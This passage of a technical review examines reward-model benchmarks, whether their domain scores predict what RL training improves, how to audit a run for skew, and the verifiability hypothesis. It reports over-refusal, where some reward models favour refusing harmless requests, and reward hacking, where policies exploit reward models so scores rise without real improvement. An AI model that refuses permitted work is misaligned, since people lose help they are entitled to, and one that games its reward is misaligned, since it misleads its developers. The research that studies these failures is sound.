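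These percentages are not comparable with RM-Bench's, because the reward model must score the best response above three others rather than one. The 77.6% on mathematics corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 78% to 92% on single pairs, depending on how often the errors fall on the same items. A reward model can therefore score low in a domain on RewardBench 2 and still provide a useful reward there.

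Malik and colleagues tested general-purpose models as judges in two ways, asking them either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each response separately from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method worked better. Judges often gave several responses the same rating. In reinforcement learning, tied ratings mean a small spread in rewards, so a judge that can pick the best response may still give a policy little to learn from.

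### Training data and base models

To find out where the differences between domains come from, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of their own. They varied the base model, which is the language model that becomes the reward model, and the preference data. The Tulu data consists of about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data of about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. These are the best results for each combination:

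| Base model | Preference data | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3 | 62.3 | 81.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9 | 60.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 63.9 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 66.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 64.5 | 78.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6 | 71.6 | 83.6 |

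For all three base models, switching from the Tulu data to the Skywork data raised accuracy on safety by 5 to 7 points and lowered accuracy on factuality by 9 to 13. Accuracy on mathematics did not change consistently and depended more on the base model. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is itself good at mathematics, scored highest with either dataset. Trained on both datasets together, it scored 71.6% on mathematics, while a reward model based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 69.9%. With only 183 mathematics items, the sampling error on each score is more than 3 points, so the smaller model may not be better, but it is surprising that it scored about as well as a much larger one.

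In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues similarly tested several reward models that other researchers had built from one base model with 60,000 comparisons each. One learned from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. On hard pairs where the right response was to refuse, the HH-RLHF model was correct 88.3% of the time and the Chatbot Arena model 8.3%. In mathematics they averaged 54.3% and 51.0%, and in code 50.8% and 50.0%. The choice of data strongly affected whether the reward models favoured refusals, but neither model learned much about mathematics or code.

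People can easily see when an answer refuses, so a few thousand comparisons may be enough to teach a reward model which behaviour to favour. Finding a mistake in a proof takes mathematical skill, which the reward model has to get mostly from its base model.

But preference data can also improve a reward model's accuracy on mathematics if there is enough of it and the labels are good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of 40 million pairs from public sources. Human annotators, who could use search engines, specialised mathematics models and tools that ran code, checked a small part of it. Language models guided by those human labels then judged further pairs, and automatic filters selected the rest. An earlier Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.8% on the mathematics section of RewardBench 2. A new version with the same base model, trained on 26 million selected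 pairs, scored 77.6%, and one that also learned from 14 million rejected pairs with their labels reversed scored 83.1%.

### Newer scores

That third version also averaged 96.0% on RM-Bench and 93.5% on its hard pairs, where the first Skywork model had scored 46.6% less than a year earlier. The overall score is a plain average of four domains, so none of them can be below 84%. The below-chance accuracy of 2024 reward models on hard mathematics and code was therefore not a permanent limit. Some of the gain could come from prompts the models had already seen, since RM-Bench took its mathematics and code problems from public tests.

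The same reward model averaged 86.5% on RewardBench 2, with 97.3% on safety, 83.1% on mathematics and 67.8% on precise instructions. The gaps between domains had shrunk but not disappeared. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench with a 27-billion-parameter judge. A judge based on a larger model from the same family scored lower on both, at 82.9% and 84.2%. Both benchmarks remain in use. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) evaluates on RM-Bench's four domains.

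The order of the domains also depends on the kind of scorer. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They used two base models of about 7 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to reason at length from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained a specialist judge for each domain and then combined these judges.

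| Judge | RM-Bench safety | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | RewardBench 2 safety | RewardBench 2 mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 85.1 | 60.0 | 50.2 | 69.8 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 96.8 | 64.8 | 53.4 | 84.0 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before training | 78.3 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 32.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, after training | 92.0 | 91.3 | 60.6 | 70.2 | 79.2 |

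With the ordinary base model, safety scores far higher than mathematics, as usual. With the reasoning model, mathematics scores higher than safety on RewardBench 2 and nearly equals it on RM-Bench. Code remains the weakest domain for both models. Su and colleagues split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairwise comparisons and required the judge to get all three right, so their scores cannot be compared with those of Malik and colleagues.

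A judge that relies on rubrics shows the same reversal. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), Rubric-RM-8B scored 61.9% on RewardBench 2's mathematics items and 37.2% on its safety items. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that on JudgeBench, another benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting judged every coding pair correctly but scored only 67.5% on knowledge questions. Strong safety scores come mainly from reward models that learned safety from preference pairs. A model that can work through a problem may judge mathematics or code better than other subjects.

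### What the safety items test

A high safety score on RewardBench 2 can be misleading, because a reward model that always preferred refusals would get nearly every safety item right, even though it would also penalize a policy for answering harmless questions. Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as contrasting one response that declines with three that comply. For example, one prompt asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The right response refuses because of the risk of infection and scarring, and the wrong ones give instructions.

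RM-Bench can detect whether a reward model favours refusals even for harmless requests, because some of its prompts should be answered. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward averaged 77.6% accuracy on those prompts and 97.5% on prompts that should be refused. StableLM 2 12B scored 38.5% and 85.9%, so it usually favoured a refusal whether or not the request was harmful.

Even the prompts that deserve an answer test only whether the reward model scores a helpful reply above a refusal. They don't test whether it can choose between two helpful replies when one contains bad advice. Refusals are also easy to recognise, since many begin with an apology and a statement that the model can't help. Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness scores that Nemotron-340B-Reward gave to right and wrong responses. The two groups separated clearly only in safety and largely overlapped in mathematics and code.

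*RMGAP*, a newer benchmark by Zhou and Li (2026), tests whether reward models can adapt to what different users want. Each of its 1,097 items has four acceptable responses that differ in style, such as in how formal or technical they are, and a prompt that only one of them suits. One item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". A short, formal answer suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Refusals play no part in the benchmark, because the safety prompts are all harmless and Zhou and Li removed responses that contained standard refusals.

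Of the 24 scorers tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on pairs, at 70.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model that ranked all four responses in a single list, was the best at choosing among them, at 49.3%, where guessing gives 25%. But it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

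The Skywork model scored 73.2% on safety, 73.1% on chat, 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. Without refusals, safety was no easier than chat. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code were correct in every response, so the low reasoning score does not reflect a failure to spot mistakes. They suggest that derivations and code leave less room for differences in style, which makes the right response harder to pick out. Two benchmarks can therefore use the same domain names but measure unrelated abilities.

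Training a policy to answer the question about sertraline requires a reward that is higher for a safe plan to stop the drug than for a dangerous one, even when both replies are polite, detailed and willing to help. Factual tests come closest to measuring this. The reward models and judges in the table scored between 74% and 87% on RewardBench 2's factuality items. On RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, where a longer answer contains a planted error, the best reward model of 2024 scored 33.9%.

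Even these tests have limitations. In RewardBench 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree on which factual answer was right, so an item can be mislabelled if both models make the same mistake. Malik and colleagues also prompted some models to insert errors, and reward models detected these more easily than errors that arose naturally. Neither benchmark has a domain for medical advice.

### Where developers do without a reward model

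RM-Bench could include mathematics and code only because known answers and unit tests showed which responses were correct. A developer who trains on the same problems can use those answers and tests as verifiers instead of the reward model, so the reward model's weakness in these domains need not harm training.

DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, published in January 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* that September, describes how the company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, entirely on problems that rules could score. The rules compared a final mathematical answer with the known one, ran programs against test cases and checked that the model had put its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because it had found that the model being trained can learn to exploit them in large-scale training. They would also have needed retraining,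 which takes computing power and complicates the process.

R1 itself also had to handle general requests, so its last stage of reinforcement learning kept rules for scoring mathematics, code and logic and used reward models for the rest. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, and another for safety on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. This stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Longer training on those rewards led to reward hacking, in which the score rises without a real improvement.

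The low scores of reward models on mathematics and code still matter for requests that verifiers do not cover. A request to explain a proof or make a program easier to read, for example, has no reference answer. Even numerical answers to everyday questions can be hard to match to a reference because people round differently and use different units, which is why Malik and colleagues checked their mathematics items by hand.

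Under DeepSeek's arrangement, reward models would score replies to a question about stopping sertraline. The safety model could penalise a reply that was unsafe by the standard of its training labels. If two replies both passed, the scores from the helpfulness model, which was trained on another language model's preference judgments, would determine which was favoured.

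## Whether domain scores predict what training improves

Researchers have found that a reward model's benchmark scores predict well which responses it selects from a fixed policy, but are a much weaker guide to how good a policy becomes after training on its scores. If domain scores did predict what a policy learns, a developer could forecast skew before training began. For example, a reward model with 97% accuracy on safety and 83% on mathematics would be likely to improve the policy's safety more than its mathematics.

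### Selecting from a fixed policy

Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 scores of their 113 reward models with best-of-16 results. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model fine-tuned only on example answers, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the team graded those picks. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87.

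Scores on single domains were also informative. The benchmark's mathematics scores predicted results on the two mathematics tests and the programming test especially well. Factuality had the highest correlation of any domain, while Focus and Ties had lower ones, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

The reward models ranged from very poor to excellent, which favoured a high correlation. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but these gave so many correct answers that it mattered less which response a reward model picked. The spread of true quality in the earlier formula was then too small. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that is often wrong but has good answers among its 16 attempts.

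### Training with seventeen reward models

The same team then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, this model (the policy) averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by their relation to the policy. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so they can't be compared.

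| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Same origin, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Same origin, preference data from other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Different origin | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the models trained with them differed by at most 1.2 points. The best result came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and trained result is about 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the one that scored 6.1%. A benchmark is therefore useful for identifying a terrible reward model, but not much help in ranking decent ones.

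The three reward models in the bottom row were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu family. One of them had the highest benchmark score and best-of-16 result of all 17 reward models, yet training with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Weakening the drift penalty did not close the gap. All three also scored high on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench.

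In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. This preference may contribute to the poor results, but the experiment does not establish the cause. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model directly.

Malik and colleagues averaged the PPO results over nine tests, so the results don't show whether mathematics scores predict gains in mathematics. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from several settings, so declines late in training may not appear in the results.

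### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In an earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which benchmark measures predict people's opinions of the trained model. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which scores reward models on 12 metrics in 12 domains. Part of the data is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, divided into overlapping groups such as mathematics, hard prompts and instruction following. The rest comes from five tests with checkable answers. For each of 2,555 prompts from these tests, a single language model wrote 32 responses, so the reward model has to find natural errors among similar answers. Frick and colleagues discarded most problems that the language model almost always or almost never solved.

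They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with nine reward models. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-reward response became the preferred one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without further scoring, raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine trained policies and some untrained models.

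The highest-rated trained policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. For these reward models, original RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human ratings.

Accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the ratings. Among the tests with checkable answers, mathematics was the best predictor. Metrics that measured whether a reward model ranked 20 chatbots in the same order as people did had almost no predictive value. A reward model can rank chatbots correctly on average while scoring many individual responses wrongly, and training depends on the scores of individual responses.

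Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest domains predicted the outcome better than its average. The correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.80 when they summarised the domain accuracies by a value near the minimum. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports a similar finding from other researchers and suggests that leaderboards should identify shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

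These results come from nine reward models. The paper's main correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many combinations of metric and domain on the same nine outcomes, so some would look good by chance. The outcome was also overall popularity, so the experiment shows that accuracy in mathematics predicted which policy people liked, but it doesn't show whether that accuracy predicted which policy became better at mathematics. Because the reward models scored only responses from the original policy, this kind of training is more like best-of-16 than PPO is.

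### Predictions within a single domain

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared accuracy with outcome in each domain. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the labels in one dataset. They treated each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect copies. They then optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each copy and measured what share this achieved of the gain from optimising directly against the ground truth. The table gives Spearman (rank) correlations between accuracy and this share.

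| Domain of the outcome | Best-of-N: accuracy in the same domain | PPO: accuracy in the same domain | PPO: best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 | Safety accuracy, 0.61 |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.48 | Safety accuracy, 0.58 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 | Code accuracy, 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 | Safety accuracy, 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 | Safety accuracy, 0.53 |

With best-of-N, a reward model's accuracy in a domain predicted the outcome in that domain reasonably well. With PPO, the correlation was weaker in every domain and almost disappeared in mathematics. Accuracy on safety items predicted the mathematics outcome better than accuracy on mathematics items did. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO.

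This experiment is the most direct evidence on the question, but its random label reversals probably damaged each reward model in every domain at once. It therefore provides little evidence about a reward that is good for code and bad for advice. The PPO runs also had no drift penalty, which makes over-optimisation more likely.

Better test items may make domain scores more predictive. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with many incorrect ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. The paper recommends making right and wrong solutions as similar as possible, so that a reward model cannot pass by recognising a superficial difference. Wen and colleagues used RewardBench items, which may partly explain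 their poor result in mathematics.

More recent benchmarks also report improvements, though the evidence is often thin. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes six tests for separate dimensions of preference and reports a strong correlation with the performance of trained models. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of generally good answers that differed in whether they met one user's personal criteria. Using six reward models and a policy of only half a billion parameters, they found that scores on their benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with no more than 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. But a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The weak correlations Shang and colleagues found persisted when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2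 itself.

### Why selection and training disagree

Choosing the best of 16 responses makes any particular response at most 16 times as likely. Suppose a policy writes a certain bad reply once in a million attempts and the reward model overrates it. With best-of-16, users would see that reply at most once in 62,500 answers. Training has no such limit, because the drift penalty discourages large changes but does not rule them out. Training can therefore move a policy towards responses that the benchmark never contained, and the reward model's accuracy on benchmark items is poor evidence of its accuracy on those responses.

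Shang and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified policy. If a reward is wrong only about very rare responses, training on it initially stays close to training on the true reward. For this guarantee to keep holding, those responses must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

Frick and colleagues note that choosing among 32 responses produces a KL divergence similar to PPO's, so distance from the starting policy may not be the whole explanation. Unlike selection, training also depends on how widely rewards are spread, and updates from one domain can affect the others.

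A grader can also reach the right verdict for a reason that stops being reliable once the policy changes. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a user whose presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A grader that prefers the first reply because of its bullets gets the benchmark item right, but a policy trained on its scores could learn to write bullets instead of showing sympathy.

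Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two AI graders that had almost the same accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance on outside tests kept improving with the first grader and collapsed with the second. In an earlier comparison with reference explanations, Gemini 3 Pro rated the written reasons unsound for 20.1% of the first grader's correct verdicts and 36.7% of the second's.

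Across a small set of graders, ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.38 with the trained policy's average result. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Lai and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound. There are too few graders to establish a general rule, and the stricter measure depends on Gemini's ratings of whether the reasons are sound.

Their results also show how a capability profile can change when the average improves. The training prompts came from Chatbot Arena. The next table lists results for three of the graders. The second is Qwen3-8B after training to give correct verdicts, and the third was also trained to give sound reasons.

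| Policy | Grader's accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Chat (Arena-Hard v2) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.6 | 50.8 | 26.5 | 53.9 |
| Untrained grader | 82.7 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| Grader trained on verdicts | 89.2 | 58.3 | 47.4 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| Grader trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8 | 64.2 | 51.5 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

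Training the grader on verdicts raised its benchmark accuracy by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with it was better at chat and worse at mathematics and code than the policy trained with the untrained grader. The two policies' average scores differed by only half a point. We cannot use the table to separate the effect of the grader from the effect of training on chat prompts, and the table appears to cover one run per grader.

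### Auditing a training run for skew

Because public benchmarks are a weak guide to what training improves, a developer needs to test the reward on the policy's own responses. The test should cover the whole reward system, not only the reward model. For each domain, the developer samples prompts not used in training, takes two responses to each from the current policy, and asks experts which is better without showing them the reward's scores. The share of pairs on which the reward agrees with the experts estimates its on-policy accuracy. In code and mathematics, a more thorough set of tests or a worked solution can replace much of the expert judgment.

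A difference between 60% and 70% agreement is worth detecting. By the earlier conversion, these figures correspond to correlations of 0.31 and 0.59, so the better reward would start improving the policy almost twice as fast if the spreads were equal. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of pairs needed in each domain:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.6 · 0.4 + 0.7 · 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

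The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Each pair should come from a different prompt, because pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Other aims need more data:

| Aim | Pairs per domain |
|---|---|
| Tell 60% from 70% in two domains | 350 |
| Do the same for every pair among five domains, correcting for ten comparisons | 600 |
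| Tell 60% from 70% when experts misjudge one pair in five at random | 1,050 |
| Tell 60% from 65% in two domains | 1,470 |

Expert errors make differences in accuracy look smaller. If experts are wrong on a random fifth of pairs, true accuracies of 60% and 70% appear as agreement rates of 56% and 62%. A developer should therefore have two experts judge some of the same pairs to learn how often they agree.

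On-policy sampling does not guarantee a good forecast. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from the model they were optimising, the correlation with the PPO outcome rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation with best-of-N fell. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs were those with a very good response and a middling one, presumably because training moves the policy towards the top of the quality range. An audit should include extra pairs of this kind and report them separately so they do not distort the overall agreement rate.

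The second half of the audit follows the policy through training. At regular intervals, the developer samples new responses to the same held-out prompts and records the average reward. Experts then compare these responses blind with the starting policy's. For each domain, the developer plots the gain in reward against the experts' preference for the new responses. A reward that keeps rising while the experts' preference levels off or falls is a sign of over-optimisation. This method adapts *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), described earlier, by using experts in place of its fixed reward model.

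If there were skew, reward would rise by similar amounts across domains, but performance would improve in only some of them. A flat curve can also mean that the policy was already good or learned little from the prompts, so the agreement rates and the curves need to be read together. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend using the degree of over-optimisation to help design benchmarks, but not treating it as the end goal.

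Average rewards can miss the beginning of a problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing them overlooks disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which have more influence on training. Its method compares the whole distribution of rewards every 300 steps. As a simpler precaution, an audit with human experts could have them read the highest-scoring responses from each domain at every checkpoint. If the reward model favours permissive replies about sertraline, that preference would appear first in these responses.

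A single training run is also weak evidence about a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that repeated runs with the same reward sometimes differed more than runs with different rewards. Even if hundreds of expert comparisons show that one trained policy is better than another, the developer needs repeated runs to tell whether the reward made the difference. If repeating a large run costs too much, the developer could repeat a smaller version and check whether the same domain falls behind each time.

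The audit depends on experts who can recognise the better response. A psychiatrist can probably tell a safe plan for stopping sertraline from a dangerous one, but in domains such as research strategy, even specialists may prefer an answer that merely sounds more convincing. Experts' random mistakes lower their rate of agreement with the reward, but mistakes they share with the reward raise it. If experts prefer confident answers and the reward also scores those answers higher, agreement will be high and the curve will keep rising while the advice gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton similarly noted that their own experiments could not capture cases where human labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

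## An experiment that varied the reward and the prompts separately

An audit can show that one domain has fallen behind, but a poor reward is only one possible cause. The usual explanation for uneven progress, the verifiability hypothesis, is that language models improve fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Where and What to Reward?* tested part of this hypothesis by changing the training prompts and the reward one at a time.

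### The verifiability hypothesis

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the hypothesis's best-known proponent. His short essay *Verifiability*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog on 16 November, contrasts two ways of automating work. Traditional software automates tasks that a programmer can specify step by step, whereas training automates tasks that a developer can verify, because a model can practise any task that produces a score. The model must be able to start the task afresh, attempt it many times and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. Mathematics, code and puzzles meet these conditions, but creative work, strategic work and tasks that combine knowledge of the world with common sense mostly do not. In a later comment that Willison also quoted, Karpathy gave explicit, verifiable reward functions as one of two reasons for the rapid progress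 of coding agents.

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a stronger version in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank many solutions to one problem. The fourth condition describes reward quality, and the fifth requires some reward spread. Wei also notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make a task easier to verify.

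Karpathy allows that a task without an automatic check can still improve through generalisation from other training, or through weaker methods such as imitation. The hypothesis therefore assumes both that checkable rewards work much better than other rewards and that what a model learns from them does not transfer far to other tasks. If either assumption is wrong, the lag in other domains needs a different explanation, perhaps that developers train less on those domains. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of what current models can do.

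### Measuring an uneven profile

To test the hypothesis, researchers need a capability profile, a list of scores by domain. Raw scores are hard to compare, since 60% may be excellent on one test and poor on another. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore compare each score with human results. If a model scores xᵢ on task i, and people average μᵢ with a standard deviation of σᵢ, then

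zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

They cut off values beyond a limit such as 3 or −3, so one vastly superhuman score doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values across tasks. It is zero for a model that is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task.

Their worked example uses two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics exam and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

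| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual puzzles, z | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between their scores. The newer model looks smoother because it improved more on the puzzles, but it had little room to improve on the exam. AIME has 15 questions, and the human average in this example is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50. A falling J can mean that a test has become too easy. Morris and colleagues use the figures to illustrate the method and do not endorse these particular tests.

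The index also cannot show what made a profile uneven. Morris and colleagues suggest that RLVR might be a cause, but they did not test this. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight cognitive abilities for several AI systems and found profiles of similar shape that differed mainly in overall level. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, and planning was among the weakest. Language and social cognition were strong even though they have no obvious automatic check, so pretraining probably shapes the profile too. Isolating the effect of the reward requires models that differ only in the reward.

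### How the experiment worked

Most comparisons between RLVR and RLHF change both the prompts and the reward. The RLVR model trains on mathematics with a verifier, and the RLHF model trains on conversation with a reward model, so a difference between them could come from either the prompts or the reward. Shangjian Yin and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, varied the prompts and the reward separately.

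The main runs all started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as an assistant, and used the same PPO settings. Each run went through its 5,000 prompts 15 times, in 60 steps of 1,024 responses. No run included a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The prompts came from three sources. *Mathematics* had competition problems. *Web* had questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering, with some from business, economics and history. *Chat* had open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, but 24% were about technology and computing.

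For mathematics, the verifier was a rule that gave 1 point if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For the web questions, a small language model checked the answer against the reference. The alternative to both verifiers was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading reward model in the comparison by Malik and colleagues. It scored the whole response without using a reference answer. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so Yin and colleagues could train on them only with the reward model.

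The table gives some of the results. AIME is a harder mathematics test than MATH500, and HumanEval and MBPP consist of short programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge, here the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct, prefers the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
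|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

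### Mathematics improved with either reward

Training on chat with a reward model raised the MATH500 score to 79.2%, and training on mathematics with a verifier raised it to 79.8%. The difference is three problems out of 500. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of their mixed runs with a different random seed, its MATH500 score changed by 2 points, so a gap of 0.6 points is too small to show that either kind of training worked better.

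The verifier did have advantages, but they were small next to the overall gains. It was ahead by 2.6 points on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, and on MBPP the verifier runs scored 61% or 62% while the reward-model runs scored between 56% and 58%. On HumanEval, models trained on mathematics prompts improved as much as models trained on chat prompts, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming.

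The chat run did not fall well behind, which suggests that checkable rewards were not what made mathematics and code improve, at least over a short run with a small model. One possible reason is that a good reward model detects some features of correct reasoning without a reference answer. Yin and colleagues also tried two smaller reward models from the same family, and the MATH500 score again ended near 79%. They did not try one that was poor at mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show how bad a reward model can be before mathematics suffers.

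### Conversation depended on the prompts and the reward

On AlpacaEval, the chat run scored 61.2% and the run that combined mathematics with a verifier scored 29.9%. Two changes account for this gap of 31.3 points in the table. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same mathematics problems adds 4.4 points, and replacing the mathematics problems with chat while keeping the reward model adds another 26.9. Responses to a competition problem differ little in quality apart from their answers, so a language model can learn little from a reward model there. Responses to the web questions can vary more, and replacing the verifier with the reward model on those questions adds 12.7 points.

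Yin and colleagues conclude that conversational gains require a reward model. The evidence is strong on the web questions but incomplete for chat, where there was no verifier to compare with the reward model. A rubric with an AI grader might have served as one. However, more checkable data does not seem to replace a reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

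Even so, training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%. Much of that rise probably came from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the base model's responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already behave as an assistant, gained little from the same training. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8% to 23.3%, compared with 35.1% after training on chat with the reward model.

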